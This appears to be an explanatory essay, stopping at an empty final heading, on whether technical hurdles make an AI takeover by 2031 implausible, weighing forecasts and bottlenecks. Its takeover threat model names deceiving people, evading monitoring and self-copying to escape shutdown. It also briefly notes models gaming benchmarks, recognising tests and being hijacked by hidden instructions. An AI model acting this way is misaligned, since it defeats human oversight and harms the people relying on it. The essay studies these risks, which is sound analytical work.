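# Do technical hurdles make a near-term AI takeover implausible?

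## What an AI takeover is, and what would have to be built first

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future, against human wishes and in a way that humans cannot reverse. The idea is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good each raised a version of it. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some people accept that it could happen in principle but think it cannot happen soon, because developers would have to build too much first. They point to hurdles, which are technical problems or shortages that developers must overcome or work around before they can build AI with a given level of capability.

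### Takeover and the events that resemble it

Policy documents generally use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Takeover is a narrower and worse case. A program that copied itself across rented servers and survived all attempts to remove it would fit the wider definition, but if it did nothing except persist, it would not be a takeover, because people would still be running human affairs.

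Accidents also fall outside the definition. An AI agent could delete a company's records against its users' wishes, or an AI fault in a power grid could kill people, but neither event would put an AI system in charge. Misuse is harder to classify. If a ruler or a company uses AI to seize power, the event is a human coup, because a human holds the power afterwards. But some people may deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. If the AI system ends up in control, the event counts as a takeover regardless of who started it.

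Societies could also gradually lose control by handing too many decisions to AI, without any system seizing control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. It could be just as serious, but technical hurdles are a weaker argument against it because it depends mainly on how widely people adopt AI and arguably needs much less new technology.

"Near-term" here means within about five years, by the end of 2031. The date matters because a shortage that held AI back until 2040 would rule out a near-term takeover but not a later one.

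### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights. The model gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written by hand. A training program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

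The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean a huge amount of data, much of it text from the internet, and train the network to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

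After pretraining, developers refine the model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use this stage to train models to reason in writing before they answer, which takes more computing power when the model is used. Engineers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in many steps. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows.

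Specialists disagree about which stage matters most. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that intelligence comes from pretraining, which trains a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other methods mostly harness it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. The two views are compatible, since a better base model can make larger gains possible later. But the balance between the stages affects how serious the technical hurdles are, because a shortage of fresh text would hurt pretraining directly and reinforcement learning much less.

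All of these stages use compute (the computing power needed to train, test or run AI models), and so does research. To find out whether a new method works, researchers typically train trial models with and without it and compare the results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond human-level AI, notes that most gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability) come from many small changes of this kind. It estimates that efficiency improves roughly 3 times a year. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the three factors gives a little over 11, which the study rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

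Five more years at that rate would increase effective compute a hundred-thousandfold. Whether the rate can last is disputed. Genewein and colleagues themselves say the trend might continue to the end of the decade without a major obstacle, or current methods might reach their natural limits by then. Ability may also grow more slowly than effective compute. If each equal step in ability requires ten times more effective compute, tenfold yearly growth produces only one step a year.

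### What benchmarks and pretraining loss measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It lets researchers compare models, but it can't distinguish the best ones once they solve nearly every task. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even a combined score is easier to use for ranking models than for judging how far apart they are, because nobody knows how much practical ability ten extra points represent. Models can also distort the results. Some find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the intended task, and leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

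Pretraining loss, by contrast, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one tenth contributes 2.30, so lower is better. The exponential of the average is called perplexity. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

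Researchers like to track loss because it changes smoothly and helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models that had about the same loss, though GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A plateau in loss would therefore not show that abilities had stopped growing.

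Pretraining loss is not currently at a plateau. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The faster decline covers less than a year, and because the sample is one company's code, the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

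### AI in December 2026

The best AI systems now work as agents, alone or in teams, on long jobs that used to need skilled people. Genewein and colleagues list several recent examples: agents moved Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and proved a result on the equations of fluid flow. There is less evidence of such success in work that is hard to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear target. Other work may not have seen the same acceleration. Instructions hidden in the material agents read can also still hijack them, and no known technique makes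 agents dependable enough for critical uses. Lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly, however. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but the software projects of the following months have made that description outdated, at least for programming. The METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is hard to make tests that keep up with the abilities most useful in AI research.

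### The three steps of a rapid takeover

Those research abilities have a special place in the usual story of how humans could lose control quickly. The story has three steps.

First, AI automates AI research. This is already happening in part. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. The same article says that nobody has yet built a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and that such a system is not inevitable. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that level of automation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole range, from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it. The wider sense is more useful here because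 progress can speed up well before AI does all of the research.

The amount of code engineers ship is an imperfect measure of research, because they can ship eight times as much without making eight times as many discoveries. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses research speed more directly, using non-public evidence of how far AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot fully check its conclusions, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to put it together.

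Two kinds of hurdles arise at this first step. AI systems may lack some of the skills that research requires, such as judging which experiments are worth running. They also need compute to run the experiments, and adding a million automated researchers would not give a laboratory any more chips.

The second step is a rapid rise in capability. In 1965 Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In Ord's version, each system builds a successor that is better at AI research than itself. The speed of this process depends partly on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to the next. The loop might fall short of an explosion, either because it only raises the speed of progress by a fixed multiple or because the gains soon dwindle.

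Ord gives several reasons why a fast loop would be dangerous. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful models. A single system with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals might also end up with an overwhelming lead.

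Most of the technical hurdles belong to this second step. Improvements may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, chips and electricity may run short, and training runs still take weeks or months no matter how clever the researcher is. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems typically levels off in an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research. The dispute about speed depends on where that point is.

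In the third step, systems with unwanted aims become able to overpower human opposition. The relevant abilities include deceiving people, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans despite obstacles, and copying themselves to new hardware so that nobody can shut them down. A system would have to combine several of these over long periods in the real world. Missing abilities are therefore a hurdle here too, as is the need for enough compute to keep running outside its owner's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI was still well short of this level. But some of its evidence was already old, since the self-copying results it reproduces come from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both far behind the current frontier.

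The steps don't have to occur together. Ordinary human-led research might eventually produce systems capable of the third step without an explosion. An explosion might also produce systems that do what people want.

Takeover depends on the aims of AI systems and the safeguards around them, as well as on their power. An AI system can acquire an aim that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. Whether a far more capable system with an unintended aim could do great harm would depend on what its owners had connected it to, what they permitted it to do and how well they watched it. Technical hurdles concern only whether anyone can build a system with the necessary power. Even if developers overcome them, takeover may still be unlikely because of the systems'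 aims or the safeguards around them.

The hurdles that sceptics cite belong to four families:

- Missing abilities: today's systems may lack skills that research or takeover requires, and more training of the current kind may not supply them.
- Scarce inputs: chips, electricity, data or money may run short before AI reaches the necessary level.
- Diminishing returns to research: each further improvement may take more effort to find than the last, until even automated researchers make little headway.
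- Slow experiments and training runs: AI researchers may think very fast and still have to wait for the computers that test their ideas.

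## The difference between showing that a hurdle exists and showing that it is decisive

A hurdle can be real without making a near-term takeover implausible. Developers may find a way round it, or it may delay them by only a year. A hurdle is decisive if it alone lowers the probability of takeover by the end of 2031 to a negligible level. What counts as negligible is partly a judgement, since some people would ignore a 2% risk of losing control of the future and others would spend a great deal to avoid it.

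### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the hurdle argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI takeover requires AI with some capability X.
2. Developers cannot build AI with X unless they overcome a hurdle H.
3. They will very probably not overcome H by the end of 2031.
4. No other route leads to X, or to takeover without X.
5. Therefore a near-term takeover is implausible.

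For example, X could be the ability to do AI research without human help, and H could be the lack of a method that lets a model keep learning from experience after its release.

People who assert premises 1 and 2 usually mean only that the route they have in mind runs through H, so the argument needs premise 4 to rule out other routes. If premises 1 and 2 are meant strictly, they already exclude those routes and premise 4 is redundant. Most such arguments leave premise 4 unstated, and many also omit the time limit in premise 3.

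In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a popular argument that large language models, the text-predicting models behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most mental tasks. Its supporters conclude that AGI would need a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. Alexander is willing to grant that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he doesn't accept that this makes it far away. That depends on how big a change developers need and how long they would take to find it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports a similar leap by the writer Kevin Kelly. He reasons that intelligence has no proper measure, that it therefore cannot grow exponentially, and that this leaves plenty of time. But an AI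 system could become dangerous by getting better at hacking or planning, whether or not anyone can measure its intelligence.

Premise 4 also covers takeovers that never involve X. Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* builds takeover scenarios while assuming that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI systems can barely improve themselves, and that they manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. Plenty of risk remains, according to the essay, because such systems could still think faster, remember more and plan better than people. If that is right, proving that an intelligence explosion is impossible would not rule out takeover. However, the essay assumes that developers have already built a hostile AGI about a hundred times faster than a person, so a sceptic who thinks a hurdle blocks AGI itself can accept all of its scenarios without giving up that objection.

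How much a hurdle matters therefore depends on whether it blocks every route to disaster or only one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) sets out one kind of disaster as a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce an accident. Humans must build an AI capable of improving itself, for instance, and their attempts to contain it and to give it safe goals must fail. If any one condition is missing, the disaster does not happen, so sceptics need to rule out only one. But the model also includes several ways of building the self-improving AI, and a hurdle that blocks one of them leaves the others open.

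### Five questions to ask of a hurdle

Each premise can fail in its own way, and the conclusion raises a further problem because it is about a probability that somebody has to estimate. That gives five questions:

- Is the hurdle real? A missing ability may have been missing only from older systems.
- Do developers have to get past it? They may be able to reach the same capability by another method, or an AI system may be able to take over without that capability.
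- How long will it last? A shortage that ends in 2029 leaves two years of the window.
- Does it stop progress or only slow it? Slower progress may still be fast enough.
- Is it already counted in the forecast that it is meant to lower? If so, subtracting it again is an error.

Whether a hurdle is decisive can depend on the period considered. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) examine the hope that scientific barriers will keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, which they call "technical plateau". Because they consider a period of a few thousand years, they give little weight to the complaints that language models cannot plan or that training data is running out, which may matter more over the next few decades. Over five years, these complaints are much stronger. A sceptic can consistently accept that a technical plateau is unlikely in the long run and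 still expect nothing dangerous by 2031.

### Ceilings, rate limits and delays

Hurdles affect progress in different ways. A ceiling is a level of ability that AI cannot exceed with the available methods. A rate limit restricts how fast AI can improve but not how far. A delay halts progress for a time, after which it resumes at its old pace.

One possible ceiling on AI capability is the "abstraction barrier" that Genewein and colleagues discuss. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable, for example, that a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could work its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus and gravitation. If they are right, single systems might level off near human ability. A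 large group of such systems might still go further, and even a firm ceiling prevents takeover only if it lies below the level that takeover requires. Sceptics often skip this last point when they say that growth must eventually level off. Alexander agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, that it must, but this leaves open how capable AI will become first.

Physical experiments limit how fast research can go. An AI system could propose new biological mechanisms very quickly, but someone would have to confirm them at the speed of chemical reactions and living organisms. Better chips would also take time, since factories have to make them. These delays could matter a great deal within five years, even though they don't limit what AI could eventually achieve.

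Alexander estimates how long the search for a new paradigm would delay progress by using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind large language models, dates from 2017, which suggests about nine years until an advance of equal size. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, which suggests sixteen years. The range around these figures is wide, and Alexander gives a 25% chance that an advance the size of the transformer arrives within three years and the same chance that one the size of deep learning arrives within five.

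Alexander's numbers fit a simple formula. If the last advance is *t* years old, the chance of waiting more than *s* years for the next is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This gives a 36% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within five years, and a 24% chance of one as big as deep learning. If a sceptic is right that AGI needs such an advance, that is a strong reason to lower a near-term forecast by about two-thirds to three-quarters, but not to call AGI implausible. The estimate is rough because it rests on very few past advances, and his list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning.

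### Chalmers's obstacles to a singularity

In an earlier attempt to sort the obstacles, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so he was not defending a near-term claim. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

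He divided the obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles prevent AI systems from building ever better successors. Humans may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each round of improvement may bring a smaller gain. Correlation obstacles arise if growth in one ability, such as programming, does not improve other abilities that people care about, such as waging war or solving social problems. Manifestation obstacles arise if humans or AI systems could build something better but do not, because of a disaster, a lack of resources, unwillingness or because someone prevents them.

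Chalmers had no conclusive argument against any of the three groups of obstacles. He thought diminishing gains were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and he called the link between abilities an open question. Overall, he was most impressed by manifestation obstacles, and he thought motives were more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion than disasters or shortages, so the barriers he considered most likely were not technical.

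Chalmers's example of diminishing gains shows how a ceiling can arise. If the first generation is 10% more intelligent, the next 5%, and the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every generation gains 10%, there is no such limit, but a hundredfold increase still takes about 48 generations. At one generation every six months, that is 24 years, and five years would bring only a 2.6-fold increase. An intelligence explosion could therefore face no structural obstacle and still be too slow for a takeover by 2031. Chalmers's scheme has no separate category for limits on speed, because he was mainly asking whether an explosion would happen. He did expect faster hardware to shorten the later generations.

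Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized this phrase in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took it to cover anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument almost empty. In the written version, Chalmers explicitly excludes this broad reading and counts as a defeater only what stops a system from using an ability it already has. He admits that resource shortages are hard to classify, because a laboratory without enough chips may lack the ability altogether. The classification doesn't matter for the near-term question, since a lack of chips would delay AI either way.

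### How much a hurdle lowers a forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of dangerous AI within five years at 40%. A sceptic then names a hurdle the forecaster had not considered. They agree that there is a 90% chance the hurdle is real, a 50% chance that there is no way round it if it is real, and a 50% chance that it then outlasts the five years. The chance that the hurdle blocks dangerous AI for those five years is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. The forecast therefore falls from 40% to 40% × (1 − 0.225), which is 31%.

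More evidence that the hurdle is real would hardly change the forecast, since even complete certainty would lower it only to 30%. The sceptic would gain much more by showing that there is no way round the hurdle, or that it will last. But even if each of these three claims had a probability of 0.9, the forecast would still be 11%. To lower it to 2%, the three probabilities would have to multiply to 0.95, which requires about 0.983 each. Few people can claim that much confidence about the future of a fast-moving technology.

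The example treats the hurdle as a wall that either blocks dangerous AI for all five years or has no effect. Delays and rate limits need a different calculation. If the chance of dangerous AI is the same every year, 40% over five years means about 10% a year. A one-year delay then lowers the forecast to 34%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 26%. Halving the speed of progress lowers it to 23%. To lower it to 2%, a delay would have to last 4.8 years, or a rate limit would have to slow progress by a factor of about 25.

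These figures understate the sceptic's case in one respect, because the risk is probably not the same every year. AI has to improve before it becomes dangerous, so a forecaster might put nearly all of the 40% in the last two years of the window. A two-year delay would then move almost all of the near-term risk to 2032 and 2033. A short delay can therefore be decisive for the claim about 2031 even if it does little to reduce the long-term risk.

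The 40% in the example is also a forecast of dangerous AI. A takeover would be less likely, because it depends on the AI's aims and on safeguards too.

### Counting the same hurdle twice

The example works only because the forecaster had overlooked the hurdle. Suppose instead that the forecaster had already given it a 22.5% chance of blocking dangerous AI. The forecast would have been about 52% without the hurdle, and allowing for it brought the forecast down to 40%. Lowering it again to 31% would count the hurdle twice.

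If the two people disagree only about how serious the hurdle is, the forecaster should multiply the old forecast by (1 − *b*₂)/(1 − *b*₁), where *b*₁ is the forecaster's original probability that the hurdle blocks dangerous AI and *b*₂ is the revised one. A forecaster who raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.225 should lower a 40% forecast to about 34%.

People seldom list the hurdles their forecasts already account for, but the forecasts differ so much that the same hurdle cannot affect them all equally. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Amodei expects something like a country of geniuses in a data centre "almost certainly no later than 2030", while Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Erdil presumably already expects serious obstacles, so pointing one out should change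 his forecast less than Amodei's.

A forecast that extends the past decade's growth in effective compute already includes the effect of every hurdle that slowed AI during that decade. For example, research has probably been getting harder the whole time, so its increasing difficulty is not by itself a reason to expect growth to slow. But a trend measured before a shortage begins does not include that shortage's full effect. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that one such shortage, of high-quality text, will arrive later this decade. Optimists can make a similar counting mistake if they extend a trend that AI assistance has already sped up and then add the same assistance again.

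### Parallel pathways and shared bottlenecks

People who expect fast progress often answer that developers are following several routes at once. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as systems more capable than large human organisations. Developers could scale up existing methods, find new paradigms, combine many AI systems into effective groups, or use AI to improve AI. Pursuing one route does not block the others, and progress on one may help the rest. If scaling stalls, developers can put more effort into new paradigms.

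The study also lists seven possible bottlenecks, with something that might counter each:

| Bottleneck | How it could hold AI back | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | New high-quality data grows too slowly | Synthetic data, simulations, learning by interaction |
| Resource demand | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Insufficient paradigm | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI | Extensions of current methods, or new ones |
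| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI that makes research more efficient |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems cannot form new concepts | Groups of systems, learning from raw experience |
| Evaluation problem | Tests cannot guide training beyond human level | AI that helps to create tests and give feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, backlash or regulation restrict development | Commercial and military competition |

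Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these bottlenecks would cause a plateau of several years or only some friction. They lean towards friction in a few cases, including harder research. Their study starts from the assumption that AGI already exists, so it is little help in judging whether AGI will arrive by 2031.

Having several routes helps most when different things could block them. If three routes each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If a single shortage would block all of them, that chance stays at 50%. The four routes to ASI are somewhere in between. A lack of fresh text would mainly hurt scaling, but a lack of chips would hurt all four, because larger models, bigger groups of AI systems and experiments with new methods all need compute. The evaluation problem could also affect all four, since developers on any route need to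 tell whether a system has improved. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case when they name a hurdle that the routes share.

### Can developers clear a hurdle quickly?

A hurdle also attracts effort. Alexander expects leading laboratories to pay little attention to new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would resume. Some evidence suggests that laboratories can change direction quickly. Genewein and colleagues report that, over about a year, the later stages of training began to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. These stages depend less on fresh human text. But laboratories may have switched because the new methods worked well, not because text was scarce. Alexander's "few months" also assumes that one of the existing ideas is good enough. If none is, money can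 pay for more attempts at a discovery but cannot guarantee one by a given date.

AI might help to clear the hurdle. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI could do the same work, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would let a developer run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this calculation covers only the thinking part of research, and the AI researchers would still need experiments. It also assumes that AI can do the work before anyone has cleared the hurdle. If AI systems lack the judgement to choose good experiments, running 18 times as many of them won't fix that. But AI can still shorten the delay by writing code while people provide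 the judgement.

Even after a breakthrough, developers need time to exploit it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and a similar delay would use up the whole window. Alexander replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up, and that laboratories now have the compute to train a new kind of model at full size almost at once. This is plausible if the new method runs well on existing chips. A method that needed different hardware, or long interaction with the physical world, would take longer to exploit.

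### What sceptics say in return

Sceptics answer that there are also hurdles nobody has identified yet. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten complains that believers in rapid progress rarely admit how much they do not know, and asks them to explain why the blind spots behind past failed predictions could not recur. The request is fair, since Genewein and colleagues call their own list of bottlenecks incomplete, and a surprise is more likely to delay a complicated project than to speed it up. The objection is strongest against forecasts that add up the time for each known step, and weaker against forecasts that extend a long trend, because developers met unexpected hurdles during that period too and the trend already reflects them. The number of unknown hurdles also matters little in itself, because each would still have to be hard to avoid and last long enough, and nobody can be 98% sure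 of that about a hurdle that nobody has identified.

Large projects also tend to overrun. If a company planned to finish a dangerously capable system at the end of 2029 and the project took about two-thirds longer than planned, the system would arrive after 2031, outside the window. Old predictions offer some support for expecting delays, since I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Overruns are a reason to distrust a developer's schedule, but not to distrust forecasts that outsiders base on how fast AI has improved. And they help the sceptic only if they delay the danger past 2031.

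The last reply concerns the burden of proof, which many sceptics place on whoever predicts an unprecedented event. The philosopher David Thorstad takes a similar line in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which calls the hypothesis radical and argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Cappelen and colleagues instead want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, not only to criticise accounts of how it might not. Chalmers asks opponents to say which obstacle they expect and supporters to argue that no obstacle will stop the process.

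Views about which claim needs defending have shifted as AI has improved. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that suggesting human-level AI before 2050 used to require strong evidence. A 2016 article took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10%. A reader of Toner's essay replied that the burden of proof still falls on those who expect fast progress, or that people should at best be uncertain.

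That fallback position is easier to defend than the claim that near-term takeover is implausible. Deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't determine how likely an event is. If nobody can show that takeover by 2031 is probable, its probability could still be 1% or 20%. A person can remain unconvinced without further argument, but calling takeover implausible is a forecast, and it needs evidence too.

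The same standard applies to people who warn about AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines the claim that economic and technical pressures will make AI systems pursue goals in a dangerous way. Nobody knows how strong those pressures are, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take. Grace argues that without measuring both, nobody can tell whether the pressures will cause a disaster within a particular time. Similarly, sceptics who name a hurdle without estimating how hard it is to avoid, or how long it will last, have not shown that it is decisive.

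## Multiplying the probabilities of many hurdles

Some sceptics do not rely on any single hurdle. They argue that AI has to clear many, and that it will probably fail to clear at least one of them in time. To put a number on this, a forecaster lists every step that must succeed, gives each a probability and multiplies. The result is a conjunctive estimate, so named because a conjunction ("A and B and C") is true only if all of its parts are. For two steps the rule is:

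P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A has happened. The probability of each further step must likewise be conditional on all the earlier ones. The combined probability falls quickly as steps are added, and even seven steps at 80% each leave only a 21% chance that all of them happen.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known estimate of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They wrote it for an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy and took over the contest's definition of the target, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this transformative AGI, and they give it ten steps:

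| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Developers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
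| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% is unlikely.

Nearly all of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to about 1%. The five possible derailments matter less, since the chance of avoiding all five over the twenty years is 38%. They matter even less over a shorter period, because if their risk is spread evenly, the chance of avoiding them all for five years is about 78%.

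Anyone who accepts the 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 should give it an even lower chance by 2031. But the estimate is for an economic event, not a takeover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap one with uneven abilities would meet their definition. A system that planned better than every human but cost $1,000 an hour would not meet it either, and could still be dangerous. A sceptic who cites the 0.4% against near-term takeover therefore has to show that takeover requires all the same steps.

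### Which steps have moved since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability to the step on running cost, and there is now much more evidence about it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

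Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The rate starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold after two years, possibly because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Suppose the first AI able to do any office job costs $2,500 an hour, and its price has to fall 100-fold, to $25. This would take a little under two years at 13-fold a year, and about three years at 4.7-fold.

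However, answering an exam question is different from doing an hour of work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

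Earlier estimates vary just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. It cites another in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on another.

Roodman and Bye's measure fits the step better in one way, because it tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance. Zhu's per-task price is closer to what an employer would pay. The choice between them matters less if prices have many years to fall. If developers built an AGI in 2038, roughly halving its price each year would cut it about 38-fold by 2043, and a 4.7-fold annual fall would cut it about 2,300-fold. Most starting prices below $1,000 an hour would therefore fall far enough by 2043 at either rate, and 16% now looks too low unless the first AGI is extremely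 expensive or its cost per task does not fall. An AGI built in 2030 would have only about a year to become cheap before the near-term window closed.

The evidence on the other technical steps is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so algorithms that can do "nearly all valuable tasks" do not yet exist, even though agents now complete large software projects. On production, the same list reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives nearly 2 billion as an upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models, which are not AGI. Neither finding is much evidence about robots.

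Nothing has derailed AI so far, which makes the remaining steps slightly more likely. If the risk of a derailing war is the same every year, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding one from 70% to about 75%.

These changes have little effect on the total. If the running-cost step were certain and the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the joint estimate would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. But the other nine might rise too, because whatever made AI that cheap to run could also help with algorithms, robots and chips. Critics of conjunctive estimates emphasize links like this.

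### The multiple-stage fallacy

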